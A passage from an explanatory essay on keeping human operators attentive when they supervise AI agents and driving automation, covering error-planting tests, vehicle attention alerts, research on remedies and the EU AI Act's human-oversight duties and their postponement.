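- **Practice.** Operators regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still recognise a mistake.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the operator catches them, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Measuring one operator this way takes a fair number of planted errors. If an operator catches 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 percent. Someone must also make sure no planted error ends up in real work.

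Seeing an error may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect fades this fast, an employer would have to plant errors almost continuously to keep people alert.

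*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) describes how a Tesla of that time reminded drivers to hold the wheel. Two seconds after the first warning, the edge of the display began to pulse. The car beeped at 15 and 25 seconds, and at 30 seconds it began to slow down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds. Most manufacturers also judged attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

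Cabrall and colleagues sort the remedies into six groups. Designers can avoid the supervisory role altogether, shorten it, or change how the driver experiences it. They can also train and select drivers, support drivers' understanding of the system, or make better use of cues from the road. Around 70 percent or more of the influential studies they surveyed recommended something from each of the last two groups. Fewer than about 5 percent recommended avoiding the role, so that a person either drives or is a passenger, although Cabrall and colleagues call this the simplest solution. Researchers who study supervision may be unlikely to propose abolishing it, so the count is weak evidence about which remedy works best.

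Engagement measures have considerable drawbacks. Half a day of unaided practice each week takes a tenth of an operator's working time, and pauses use up some of the time the agent saves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long people spend on each review is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. Operators who know about the tracking could leave a page open to look thorough. People tend to dislike systems that make them think before accepting advice, and in Buçinca's experiment with meals, such systems did not improve overall accuracy.

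The burden of keeping a supervisor alert is easiest to justify when no test or limit can replace human judgement, as when an agent helps to choose between job applicants. When a developer could run the agent in a test environment, doing so is usually easier and more dependable than trying to keep the developer alert. Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposals from research on many kinds of automation, and some of the proposals are new, so nobody yet knows how well they would work together for people who supervise AI agents.

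### What EU law requires

For some systems, human oversight is a legal duty. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require it for "high-risk" AI, as Langer (2026) notes. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 14 obliges providers to design such systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
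- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment come mainly under their own safety laws, military systems are exempt, and ordinary coding agents are not high-risk.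 Article 14 will therefore not directly protect most of the people who constantly supervise machines today.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, not constant watching. This leaves room for limits, checkpoints and calls for help. People must still be able to oversee the system effectively, and a stop button alone may not be enough. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. Users who lack these risk becoming "liability sponges", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. A company could give a recruiter full authority to overrule an AI's rankings but only ten seconds per applicant. A court would then have to decide whether the recruiter could oversee the system effectively.
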